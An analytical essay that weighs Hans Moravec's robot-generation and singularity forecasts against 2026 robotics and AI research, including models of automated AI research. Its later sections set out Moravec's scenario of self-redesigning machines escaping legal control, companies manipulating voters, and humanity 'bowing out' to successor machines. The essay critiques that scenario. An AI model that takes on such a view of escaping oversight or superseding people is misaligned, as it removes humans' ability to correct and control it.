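Moravec was right that transport and cleaning would be the first large markets. In 2003 he counted about 100,000 self-guided vehicles at work worldwide, almost fifty years after the first one. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that in 2025 alone, suppliers sold 117,500 robots for transport and logistics and almost 34.2 million consumer robots, most of them domestic. The federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports a record number of industrial robots in use.

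Moravec wrongly expected vacuum cleaners to gain arms and develop into general helpers, with sales of each product funding the next. Suppliers sold only about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, one for every 4,900 consumer robots. Universal robots do not need a human shape, but humanoids are the machines that companies now promote as general helpers.

### Humanoid and household robots in late 2026

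Humanoid sales are growing quickly. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year so far, according to the industry news site HumanoidMegaHub. The federation includes only robots taller than 140 centimetres, so its count may not be comparable with Counterpoint's. Most of the recent growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues, so it is weak evidence of whether the robots can do housework.

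The International Federation of Robotics finds that most current uses of humanoid robots are specialised and often require teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. It also reports high training and maintenance costs, unfinished safety standards and the lack of a strong business case, especially in industry.

Companies are still testing whether humanoids are worth their cost in warehouses. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) describes a four-year plan that depends on successful trials. Robot.com's wheeled humanoid, R-noid, packs orders and loads boxes, according to *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026). Moravec also expected the first universal robots to use wheels.

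Batteries remain a problem. In 1991 Moravec estimated that lead-acid batteries for a day's work made up about a third of a mobile robot's weight. He hoped that lighter batteries, stronger magnets and composite materials would produce a robot with roughly the size, strength and endurance of a person. According to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, while work shifts last eight to twelve hours.

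The closest match to the 2010 forecast is a cleaning service in San Francisco. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August 2026 that Tau Robotics was renting out humanoids at $30 an hour to vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash. The pilot was open to 1,000 households. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, so it needs about 1,670 paid hours, or 42 weeks at 40 hours a week, to cover that cost, not counting repairs, electricity and any human supervision.

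Much cheaper household robots exist, but owners have to do more of the work. Ghoshal (2026), in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, describes the Nori A3, a $1,688 humanoid that users customise and train. Adjusted for inflation, that is less than the roughly $1,000 Moravec had planned for a consumer robot. The Nori A3's maker was preparing a second batch of only 100, and Ghoshal wrote that companies had only just begun making promises and taking pre-orders for such machines.

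Experts told CBS News that wider adoption would take years. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) is more optimistic and suggests that homes may be the first to adopt them. Even on that view, Moravec's first generation is at least sixteen years behind his 1999 schedule and at least six years behind his 2003 schedule, which put the first broadly competent universal robots at "perhaps" 2020.

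### The second generation: learning from reward

Moravec expected the mouse generation, due in about 2020, to learn from signals of pleasure and pain. The modern version of this idea is reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes it as especially useful for precise contact, long tasks and recovery from disturbances.

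Reinforcement learning has proved as tedious on physical robots as Moravec feared. Attempts are slow, the equipment wears out, resetting the scene after each attempt takes a lot of work, and some actions are dangerous. A reward given only at the end is simple and reliable, but in a long task it comes too rarely for the robot to learn which steps were good.

Engineers have improved on Moravec's rule of rewarding or penalising whatever the robot did recently by training a value function, which estimates how much the current situation and action contribute to eventual success. A robot can then get credit for a good grip long before it finishes cooking. A system called VLAC uses a model that processes images and text to estimate how far a real robot has got with its task, and the robot learns from those estimates.

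Learning from reward usually comes later in training, after a robot already has some competence. Much of that competence comes from imitating recorded demonstrations, an ability Moravec assigned to the third generation. He also imagined the second-generation robot adapting in its owner's kitchen, whereas developers now do most of the training before delivery. Today's robots therefore use methods from both generations but lack some of the abilities he predicted for each.

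### The third generation: robots that picture the next step

Many of the most capable research robots now use vision-language-action models. Developers start with a neural network trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. The finished model receives recent camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". It predicts a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out some of them, and the model then makes a new prediction using new images.

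Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe such a model, from the company Physical Intelligence, in *π0.7*. It has about five billion parameters (adjustable values), 860 million of them in the part that generates movements. They trained it on many kinds of recordings, including failures. A model that imitated everything would learn an average of good and bad behaviour, so they labelled the recordings with their speed, a quality score from one to five and any mistakes. Operators can then ask the robot for a fast, high-quality performance without mistakes. The labels partly serve the same purpose as Moravec's "good" and "bad" signals.

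A separate world model generates images of what the robot's cameras should see after the next step, such as an open fridge door. The robot then moves to make its view match those images. The world model learned partly from images and videos on the web, so its developers did not have to describe every object by hand, a job Moravec had expected thousands of programmers to do.

This is a limited form of the imagination Moravec forecast for the third generation. The world model gives the robot a picture to aim for in the near future, whereas Moravec's robot would rehearse the whole dinner. He expected that ability around 2030, so it is too early to call this forecast a failure.

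Ai and colleagues report that the model π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a type of robot that had never been trained to fold laundry, and did so about as well as expert human operators controlling that robot on their first attempts. It operated an espresso machine as well as more specialised models improved with reinforcement learning. A person could also talk it through an unfamiliar job, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. The developers then used the recorded instructions to train a planner, so the robot could do the job without help. This is fairly close to Moravec's idea of an owner training a robot by voice.

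### Success rates under different conditions

Success rates depend heavily on how familiar the task is. In *LM-X* (2026), researchers trained a model of that name on demonstrations of each task before testing it on four types of robot. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tests another model, VLAct, on one-arm and two-arm tasks. *In-Context VLA* (2026) uses simulated tabletop tasks, many with unfamiliar containers. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) provides an inexpensive set of real tasks that other laboratories can reproduce.

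| Source | Task and conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Data Scaling* | Short, familiar one-arm tasks, 10 trials each | 92.5% |
| *Beyond Data Scaling* | Two-arm tasks, 10 trials each | 72% |
| *LM-X* | Three tasks on the Astribot S1 robot, 20 trials each | 85% |
| *LM-X* | Two tasks on the Loong S1, a robot absent from the model's earlier training, 20 trials each | 80% |
| *In-Context VLA* | 24 simulated tabletop tasks, best model | 59.5% |
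| *VLA-REPLICA* | Eight real tasks in conditions unlike the training data, 15 trials each | 27% |

The rows cover different robots and tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the models. They show that a robot that scores well on practised tasks may still be far from a general helper, which would face unfamiliar objects and rooms every day.

The robot in the last row was surprisingly weak at counting, which was among the first things computers did well. It put bread on a plate in 11 of 15 attempts and folded a towel in 7. Four other tasks required it to repeat an action or move objects a specified number of times, and it succeeded in only 6 of 60 attempts. It never shook pepper the right number of times. A likely reason is that a model that chooses its next movement from recent images can lose count unless its designers give it a suitable memory.

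### Reasoning without a robot underneath

Reasoning programs have advanced much further. By November 2026, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. AI systems had also proved other long-standing conjectures, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 1991 Moravec forecast that reasoning programs would be far superhuman within forty years, or by about 2031. In mathematics, at least, this came true roughly five years early.

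Moravec expected reasoning programs to descend from theorem provers and expert systems, but today's leading reasoning systems are neural networks, as are the robot models in the table. In 1991 he listed neural networks, expert systems and fuzzy logic as fads whose supporters produced simple demonstrations, then got stuck on real problems of perception and movement. By 1998, however, he had noticed that larger programs learned most of their content from examples, and he expected learning to become more important as computers improved.

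Moravec also expected robots to get everyday common sense from their world models. The main alternative in 1991 was Cyc, a project to write common sense down by hand, which its developers estimated would take more than 100 million logical statements. Language models instead learned a great deal of common sense from text. Moravec had illustrated what reasoning programs lacked with the mistake of treating a broken bicycle with antibiotics. Language models can explain why that would not work, although they have never handled a bicycle.

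Reasoning, an important fourth-generation ability, therefore arrived before the second and third generations were complete, and it was not built on a robot's model of the world. The fourth-generation robot has not arrived because it also needs human-level perception and movement, which proving a theorem does not require.

*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports an experiment with a robot using π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. The robot moved named objects to a basket or plate in 19 of 20 attempts. It failed all 20 attempts when the researchers described the object indirectly, as an ingredient of ratatouille, something a child sleeps with, something to fix a mug or something that controls a cursor. It had moved three of these four objects (the eggplant, the doll and the computer mouse) successfully when they were named.

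The researchers' own system, Pigey, succeeded in all 20 attempts at both kinds of task. It could also pick out the smallest object or the odd one out, which π0.5 never managed. This resembles Moravec's plan to join reasoning to a robot, but the researchers have joined them before the robot can handle most household work.

Developers have also reversed Moravec's order. He wanted to build perception and movement first and then add reasoning. π0.7 starts with Gemma 3, a model that already contains a great deal of knowledge about images and language, and is then trained to move. Moravec had once predicted that the two approaches would meet in the middle, but so far most of the general knowledge has come from the approach that starts with reasoning.

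### The flood and the animal ladder

Moravec described this imbalance in 1991, long before it became so large, writing that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", the idea now called Moravec's paradox. He estimated that average computers were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. For arithmetic, he compared a computer that had produced over a billion digits of pi in 1989 with William Shanks, who spent several years in the nineteenth century calculating 707 digits and got everything after the 527th wrong.

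In 1998 he described the paradox as a landscape in which height represents how good people are at a skill. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are mountain peaks. Growing computing power is a flood. It had covered the lowlands half a century earlier and was reaching the foothills by 1998. At the same rate, it would cover the peaks in another fifty years, around 2048.

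Moravec's flood metaphor and his four robot generations put abilities in nearly opposite orders. In the flood, computers learn to prove theorems long before they gain manual skill, while the robot generations learn to move and handle objects first and reason abstractly last. Moravec could hold both views because the flood describes computers in general, including those that sit on desks, while the robot generations are complete machines that have to work in the physical world at every stage.

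Progress up to 2026 fits Moravec's image of a rising flood much better than his ladder of robot generations. Anyone who took the ladder as a timetable for machine intelligence would have expected home robots with lizard-like intelligence well before an AI proved a famous conjecture. Even for robots alone, the ladder gets the order partly wrong, since robots now draw on a language model's general knowledge while they are still learning to use their hands.

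The flood picture also has a weakness. It places social interaction among the highest peaks, yet chatbots can hold long conversations on almost any subject, while robots still have trouble handling towels. Written conversation is only part of social life, and a chatbot cannot pick up a crying child to comfort her. But machines mastered written conversation unexpectedly early. In Moravec's picture, the order depends on how well evolution prepared people for each skill. Evolution prepared us well for conversation, so something else must have made it easier for machines.

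### Why skilled hands are taking longer

The most obvious difference is the supply of examples. People have already produced vast amounts of text, mathematics and computer code, but developers have to record most robot movements themselves. Text rarely specifies how hard to squeeze a tomato, and a video does not measure the force in a person's fingers. To make up for this shortage, developers trained π0.7 on failed attempts, recordings from many types of robot, videos of people and material from the web.

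VLAct's additional training raised success on familiar one-arm tasks to 92.5%, compared with 77.5% for a similar model without it, and on two-arm tasks from 44% to 72%. But success depends on more than the number of examples. On the three Astribot tasks, LM-X succeeded in 51 of 60 attempts, while a rival model trained on the same demonstrations succeeded in 20. The models' earlier training differed, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap came from a better design.

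Robots may also have too little computing power on board. At 16 bits per parameter, π0.7 needs about 10,000 megabytes and would fit on an RTX 5090 graphics card. Its world model is based on an image model with 14 billion parameters, which would need another 28,000 megabytes, and the two together exceed the card's 32,000 megabytes. HumanoidMegaHub reported in December 2026 that Amazon had a 62-billion-parameter model running on 500 robots. That model would need about 124,000 megabytes at the same precision. A robot also has only a fraction of a second to stop a glass from tipping over, while a reasoning program in a data centre can spend hours on a proof and use far more memory.

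Teleoperation is evidence that limited on-board computing is not the main obstacle for slower jobs. If a person can control a robot's arms over a network connection, a data centre could send commands over the same connection. The person's success also shows that the robot's body is good enough for the task. For jobs such as folding laundry, which do not require split-second reactions, developers seem to lack a good enough control program more than the hardware to run it. On-board computing matters more where a delay or lost connection would be dangerous.

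This also weakens Moravec's own explanation, that seeing and moving simply need more computation. A consumer graphics card now has computing power on the scale he assigned to a brain, and data centres have millions of times more. His explanation may still be partly right, because a card's memory is far smaller than his estimate for the brain, and few robots carry even that much hardware. But more computing power alone would not provide the missing records of physical skill.

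Mistakes also do much less harm in mathematics than in a kitchen. If a program finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 independent attempts (1 − 0.99^300), and a proof-checking program can discard the failures. A robot has to get every step right. If a job has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each with a probability of 92.5%, the VLAct rate, it finishes the job without a fault only 46% of the time (0.925^10).

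This comparison understates the robot's chance of finishing if it can notice a mistake and recover. With one harmless second attempt at each step, that chance rises to about 95%. The robot can try again after dropping a towel, but not after dropping a wine glass. Improving recovery may therefore be as valuable as improving the first attempt, which is one reason developers use reinforcement learning despite its cost.

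Customers expect robots to succeed far more than 95% of the time. Moravec's standard was six months without a serious fault. A household robot that does 20 tasks a day would do about 3,600 in six months. To have even a 50% chance of completing them all without a failure, it could fail only about once in 5,200 tasks. It would fail more than once a day at a success rate of 92.5%, and about every 50 days even at 99.9%. Some of these failures would be minor, but a robot that often needs help saves its owner little work.

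Showing that a robot meets this standard also takes a lot of time. If a robot completes *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Demonstrating a rate below one in 5,200 therefore takes roughly 15,600 faultless trials. At two minutes per trial, including time to reset the scene, one robot would need 520 hours. The laboratory results above come from 5 to 20 trials per task, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate of only 55%.

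If the main obstacle is a shortage of recordings, robots could improve quickly once tens of thousands of them are at work and sending back data, much as Moravec hoped a robot industry would. If the main obstacle is reliability, progress will be slower, because the rarest faults take longest to find. The small pilot projects of 2026 suggest that poor reliability is holding back sales, and therefore the supply of data from ordinary homes.

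## The pace beyond human ability and the place left for people

Moravec expected machines to pass human ability within ten years of reaching it. At the end of his 1999 article, he imagined mass-produced robot scientists working cheaply and ever more effectively, and predicted that they would discover most of the scientific knowledge that exists in 2050. This is a bold claim, because if the robots start in 2040, they must discover more in ten years than people had in all the centuries before.

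In *Mind Children*, Moravec's robot already reasons far better than a person by the time it sees and moves as well as one, so his forecast contains no single moment when machines and people are equal. A robot reaches human level only when its weakest ability catches up, which makes a short gap between human-level and superhuman robots more plausible.

In *The Age of Robots*, an early version of the fifth chapter of *Robot*, Moravec (1993) also dated some later stages: a short run in the early 2000s, a medium run around 2050 and a long run from 2100. The last heading remains in the book, from which Jim Fehlinger posted page-numbered quotations to a mailing list in 2001. These dates are for changes in how people live alongside machines, not for levels of machine intelligence. Moravec expected people to lose their jobs first, then live in retirement, and finally share the solar system with machines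 they don't control.

### Computers that help to design computers

Moravec used equations to explore the speed of progress beyond human level. They build on an argument by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who wrote in a 1993 essay that machines more intelligent than people would greatly speed up progress, partly by creating still more intelligent machines. Vinge called this the technological singularity. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, and Moravec wanted to know which assumptions produce one at a finite date.

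Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let *W* stand for the world's knowledge and *V* for computer speed. He assumed that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor:

*V* = e^*W*

Moravec was thinking of independent innovations. A better sorting method might halve the computation a task needs, a better processor design might double the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a better type of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they would make the computer eight times as effective.

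If a constant number of people work at a steady pace, knowledge grows by the same amount each year (d*W*/d*t* = 1). Speed then grows as e^*t*, which is ordinary exponential growth. If computers do all the research, in proportion to their speed, d*W*/d*t* = *V* and speed becomes infinite at a finite time. Moravec considered a mixture of the two most realistic:

d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*

The 1 represents human work, and *V* represents machine work. If *t* = 0 marks the singularity and earlier times are negative, the solution is *V* = 1/(e^(−*t*) − 1).

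This equation explains how Moravec could believe in both steady progress and runaway growth at the end. The share of research that machines do is *V*/(1 + *V*), which simplifies to e^*t*. This share stays tiny for a long time, doubling at the same regular interval as computer speed would if people did all the work. The table measures time back from the singularity in those doubling times.

| Doubling times left | Machines' share of research | Pace of research (people alone = 1) |
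|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.001 |
| 5 | 3% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 15 |

The table covers about 21 years at the 25-month doubling time of Moravec's robot timetable. In the first ten years, machines speed up research by 3% at most, which someone planning a new robot generation every decade could ignore. Most of the acceleration comes in the last two years.

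Moravec left out the constants that would turn these times into dates. For example, if machines reached human level in 2040 and were then doing half of all research, computer speed would become infinite in 2042.

The model doesn't fit Moravec's own history of computing well. He had written that the doubling time halved by the 1990s partly because engineers were using computers to design computers. In the model, research reaches twice its human pace one ordinary doubling time before the singularity. If machine help explained the whole speed-up, the model would predict infinitely fast computers soon after 2000. Competition and a growing market probably explain much of the speed-up, but the model still seems to make the feedback too strong.

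Moravec called the assumption that computing speed grows exponentially with knowledge (*V* = e^*W*) "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or less useful, and searching a larger store takes more computation. He tried weaker assumptions, such as *V* = e^√*W*, and still got a singularity. Growth stayed exponential when speed was proportional to knowledge (*V* = *W*), but *V* = *W*² gave a singularity. The square could arise if both the number of computers and the power of each grew in proportion to knowledge. He was surprised that the singularity appeared somewhere between *W* and *W*², where he had expected tame behaviour.

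Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes a similar model that does give times in years, developed in 1985 by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. It starts when machines are almost as capable as human researchers, and it assumes that computing per dollar doubles every four years. If spending on AI initially enlarges the research community by 10% a year, the singularity comes after about 11 years. At 100% a year it takes under five years, and at 1% more than 21. Moravec's decade is therefore a reasonable guess under such assumptions, but it depends on how much people initially invest in machine researchers.

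### The singularity that recedes

Moravec replaced his equations four years later with a simpler set. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used a single quantity *x*, which one can think of as knowledge, and made its growth depend on its own size:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*^((*n*+1)/*n*), starting from *x* = 1

The solution is *x* = (*n*/(*n* − *t*))^*n*, which becomes infinite at *t* = *n*. An exponent of 1 in the growth equation would give plain exponential growth. With *n* = 10 the exponent is 1.1, and at *t* = 5 the formula gives 2^10, or 1,024, compared with 148 for the plain exponential. At *t* = 10, when *x* becomes infinite, the plain exponential has reached about 22,000.

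The value of *x* reaches infinity so soon because the doublings get shorter. With *n* = 10, each takes about 93% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. If *n* is larger, the doublings shorten more slowly and the singularity comes later. With *n* = 100, it comes at *t* = 100, and *x* is only 169 at *t* = 5, barely ahead of the exponential. But there is still a singularity whenever the exponent is above 1.

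Moravec also looked for growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. He found that d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 + log *x*) gives *x* = e^(e^*t* − 1). At *t* = 3, *x* is about 190 million, compared with 20 for the plain exponential, but it stays finite at all later times. Squaring the factor in brackets brings back the singularity, at *t* = 1.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil discussed these equations with Moravec and Vinge. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil found it hard to justify an exponent above 1. He preferred growth without a singularity, arguing that a network's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of the number of users.

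No one could measure progress precisely enough to tell an exponent of 1.00 from one of 1.01, although only the second leads to infinity. Sandberg therefore treats a mathematical singularity as a sign that a model has stopped applying, because factors it leaves out will become important first. Human population, for example, followed a curve of this kind, with *n* = 1, until about 1970. One fit predicted an infinite population in November 2026, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) noted a month beforehand, but population growth had slowed long before that date.

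### The mailing-list exchange of 1999

In his November 1999 message about Moravec's slipping dates, Hal Finney also criticised the first set of equations. He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, along with "friction" from coordinating ever more computers and people.

Billy Brown replied two days later that neither problem would matter anytime soon. He argued that improving computers is more like improving factories than making aeroplanes faster, because engineers can get around a physical limit in many ways. He added that automation was replacing inefficient dealings between people with efficient dealings between programs. He saw no hard limit on coordination until the speed of light made signals between machines too slow.

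Hanson, who had debated Moravec the year before, thought both men were overlooking a more serious problem. Anyone can write equations with or without singularities, but economists had spent fifty years studying which ones fit actual growth, and he suggested starting with those. In a typical model, each input to growth, such as technology, population or machinery, has an exponent below 1, so increasing it alone brings diminishing returns. If the exponents add up to more than 1, increasing all the inputs together brings increasing returns.

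For example, suppose the growth of knowledge depends on existing knowledge with an exponent of 0.7 and on the number of researchers with an exponent of 0.4. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of knowledge takes longer than the last. If machines replace the researchers and their number rises in proportion to knowledge, the exponents add up to 1.1, and growth follows Moravec's curve for *n* = 10. Growth of this kind requires automation to raise the total above 1, which Moravec's equations assume.

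### Models of automated AI research

Economists and AI researchers have since built models of the kind Hanson wanted. Many concern a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional chips. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* describes the usual equation, whose main parameters are λ, which measures how much progress increases with more research labour, and β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth becomes explosive if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for instance, *r* is 1.2 and the equation again becomes Moravec's with an exponent of 1.1.

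Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows, and finds that software probably improves faster. If so, the first systems able to take over AI development might create much better ones within months.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. Suppose research effort grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. If software efficiency doubles each year, *r* is about 0.8, too low for an explosion. If it grows tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, *r* is about 2.5, high enough for one. These figures are rough because they leave out the computing power that researchers use for experiments.

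A shortage of chips could stop the process even if *r* is high, because AI researchers need computing to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how easily additional researchers can make up for a fixed amount of computing. If they are a poor substitute, research effort hits a ceiling no matter how many researchers are added. An explosion is then possible only if existing knowledge speeds up further discovery so much that a constant number of human researchers could have started one. If they are a good substitute, an explosion looks at least possible.

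The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different objection to infinite growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He focuses on the generation time, which is how long one improvement in AI takes to lead to the next. If developers need at least three months to build and test each system, ten years allow at most 40 generations, and 40 finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. A true singularity requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

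In Moravec's formula, if *n* = 10 and the first doubling takes a year, the hundredth doubling takes about nine hours. Nobody could build a chip factory or train a large model in that time. Ord points out that growth can still be faster than exponential without a singularity, as in Moravec's intermediate cases. The difference might hardly matter to people living through such growth.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also revives Finney's worry about coordination. It argues that in the past, shortages of researchers and equipment usually held back technology more than the difficulty of dividing up the work. If AI makes research labour abundant, dividing the work may become the main problem. Brown's reply, that programs coordinate more efficiently than people, may be right about the effort of communicating, but more efficient coordination doesn't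 help when one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next.

Other economists find that an explosion is easier to start if AI spreads beyond software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes links between fields of research and the extra research funding that a richer economy provides. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Moravec's equations include a basic version of this wider feedback loop, since in them better computers help produce knowledge of every kind.

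### Robots that build robots

Moravec's fourth-generation robots could also build things, including other robots. The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of an economy that AI can run without human labour, and found that this ability matters more for growth than automated research does. If machines can produce more machines, growth rises dramatically under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research speeds up the change but may not cause it alone.

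AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to estimate how fast physical output would grow if machines did all the work. Output would double about once a year, instead of once every few decades as now. This growth would be exponential, with no singularity, but ten years of it would increase output about a thousandfold. In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview about the estimate, its author says it holds even with heavy regulation and that shortages of raw materials are not a hard barrier.

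The estimate assumes free robot labour. AI Frontiers describes the necessary machinery as relatively easy to build, but in 2026 controlling it skilfully is the bigger problem. Automated research could therefore arrive well before automated factories, whereas Moravec expected a single machine to be able to do both research and factory work.

### Retirement for the whole human race

Moravec expected that by 2050 there would be companies with no human employees and, in the 1999 article, no human investors either. He had described the danger to people's livelihoods in 1993. People who lose their jobs in farming and manufacturing can sell services to one another, but robots don't buy entertainment, so money flows to the factories and never comes back. In the extreme case, robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.

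His solution was to tax the companies and pay everyone a pension. Governments would gradually lower the retirement age to birth. He also mentioned a proposal by James Albus, an automation expert in the US government, to give every citizen shares in automated industries. Moravec thought people would adapt easily, because hunter-gatherers in good locations had worked only a few hours every several days. He also pointed to the oil-rich Gulf states, where foreign workers did the work that robots would do and most citizens seemed content.

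In Moravec's forecast, people would stay in charge because they could vote and robots could not, which would let them set taxes and write laws for companies. He wanted to build those laws into the companies' software. As in his robots, powerful reasoning programs would make plans, while much simpler modules judged which outcomes were desirable. Those modules might contain all of corporate law, with rules to protect human rights and break up companies that grow too large. He saw nothing wrong with denying such machines rights, since engineers could build them to enjoy serving.

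Moravec expected these companies to have no desire to cheat, although they might interpret the laws creatively until people adjusted the wording. If a company broke free, "police" clauses would oblige the others to stop trading with it or use force against it. When Platt objected in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, that this system of rules enforcing other rules seemed unstable, Moravec agreed. He said, "Everything will depend on the way in which we create it," and called writing these laws the most important thing humanity would ever do.

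### Wild machines and mind transfer

Moravec thought the most serious danger would come from space. High taxes on Earth and the need for large, risky experiments would push companies to move research to the asteroids, where a small "seed" factory could grow using local materials. If its output doubled every year, a one-tonne seed would become a million tonnes of machinery in 20 years. If the parent company then went bankrupt, nobody would supervise the machines it left behind. Moravec told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

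Moravec called these abandoned machines "Exes", short for ex-companies. The laws in their software would lose their force because the machines would keep redesigning themselves without human voters to direct them. They would trade and cooperate, but those that fell behind might be taken apart for their materials. He expected the Exes to outgrow the machines on Earth and eventually want the planet too. Fehlinger quotes him as writing in *Robot* that "the genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever."

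People who wanted to keep up could become Exes themselves through an operation Moravec described in 1991. A robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that reproduces its signals. When the patient is satisfied with the match, the program takes over and the surgeon removes the tissue, then moves on to the next layer. At the end the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer, which the surgeon connects to a new body. The patient can then choose to think 10,000 times faster.

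Moravec's rules would ban such people from Earth, because a former human with unlimited powers and no built-in laws might be dangerous. They would give up their vote, their pension and police protection in return for enough money to settle in space. The rules might allow a more contented copy of the person to stay on Earth.

The hardware for this would probably come much later than human-level robots. On Moravec's timetable, computers able to simulate the detailed electrical behaviour of a brain arrive near the end of the century. Making the simulation 10,000 times faster would take 13.3 more doublings, or 28 years. The surgeon would need less computing power if a simpler program reproduced the signals well enough, but nobody knows how simple it could be.

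It is also unclear whether the patient would survive. Moravec had argued since high school that if someone replaced a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, there would be no point at which the person disappeared. Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, answers with an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. One can interpret the changing states of a waterfall as the steps of any program, so if running the right program were enough for a mind, the waterfall would have one. Most people would reject the theory for this reason, but Moravec accepted that even a rock can be interpreted as conscious.

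Putnam's argument challenges the view that computation alone creates a mind. A defender of that view could reply that the parts must also cause one another's activity in the right way, as the replacement parts in Moravec's operation do and the states of a waterfall do not. Moravec could not have given this reply without contradicting his own view of consciousness.

### The case against being succeeded

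Moravec did not regard the end of humanity as a defeat. In *Mind Children*, he had already imagined a world where the human race has been "swept away by the tide of cultural change". In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he called future machines our progeny and humanity's best hope for a long-term future. He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". "Tame" superintelligences could look after us for a while, but the future belonged to the "wild" ones.

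Many readers were appalled. Platt reported that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that Roger Penrose had twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific". Moravec's supporters found this reaction strange. Easton (1999) wrote in *The Reference Library* that the ideas were not terribly strange to anyone who had grown up with science fiction.

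Moravec told Platt that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. However, parents usually choose to have children, and children do not normally take their parents' home apart for materials, as the robots might. The comparison also assumes that the machines would carry on what people value. Moravec argued that they would, because they would learn from us and because a reputation for decency would be useful to beings that live for a very long time. But such a reputation matters among beings that can help or harm one another, and by his own account people would have little to offer the Exes.

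He also said that nobody would be forced to accept the change, since customers could decide whether to buy each new generation of robot. But people buy a cleaning robot to get a cleaner floor, and those who refuse to buy one still have to live with the change. Moravec seemed to accept this when he compared people like himself to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder".

Holt doubted that anyone would bother to build human-level robots, because people can already do everything such robots could do, and producing more people is cheap and takes no special skill. This is the weakest of the objections, because people take two decades to raise and need wages, whereas a factory can copy a trained robot as soon as it has the parts.

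### Time to correct mistakes

Moravec's timetable seems to offer some protection, because people would live with weaker robots for about thirty years before robots reached human intelligence. In that time, people could correct mistakes as they appeared, much as engineers fix faults in commercial robots. Moravec expected the laws for robot companies to need a similar period of adjustment.

But the early mistakes would differ in kind from the later ones. Engineers who fix a kitchen robot that keeps banging its elbow learn nothing about how a superintelligent company will interpret tax law. That problem appears only with the fourth generation, when Moravec expected machines to move far ahead of people within ten years. The timing is worse under his 1999 equation, because nearly all the acceleration comes after machines are doing a large share of the research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*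 raises the related problem of how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. Five doubling times before Moravec's singularity, the two differ by only 3%.

The people responsible for correcting the mistakes might also lose the ability to judge them. Moravec expected companies to build detailed models of human psychology to win customers, and to manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who must maintain the laws that govern the companies, but he mentioned no safeguard against companies influencing votes as skilfully as they sell products.

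Even a successful correction might not achieve what most people want. Moravec was trying to arrange a comfortable retirement for people before the machines took over, not to prevent the takeover. People who want to stay in control permanently would need to be able to stop at the third generation or keep the fourth from expanding beyond their reach. His plan lets voters restrict machines on Earth but sends the fastest-growing ones into space.
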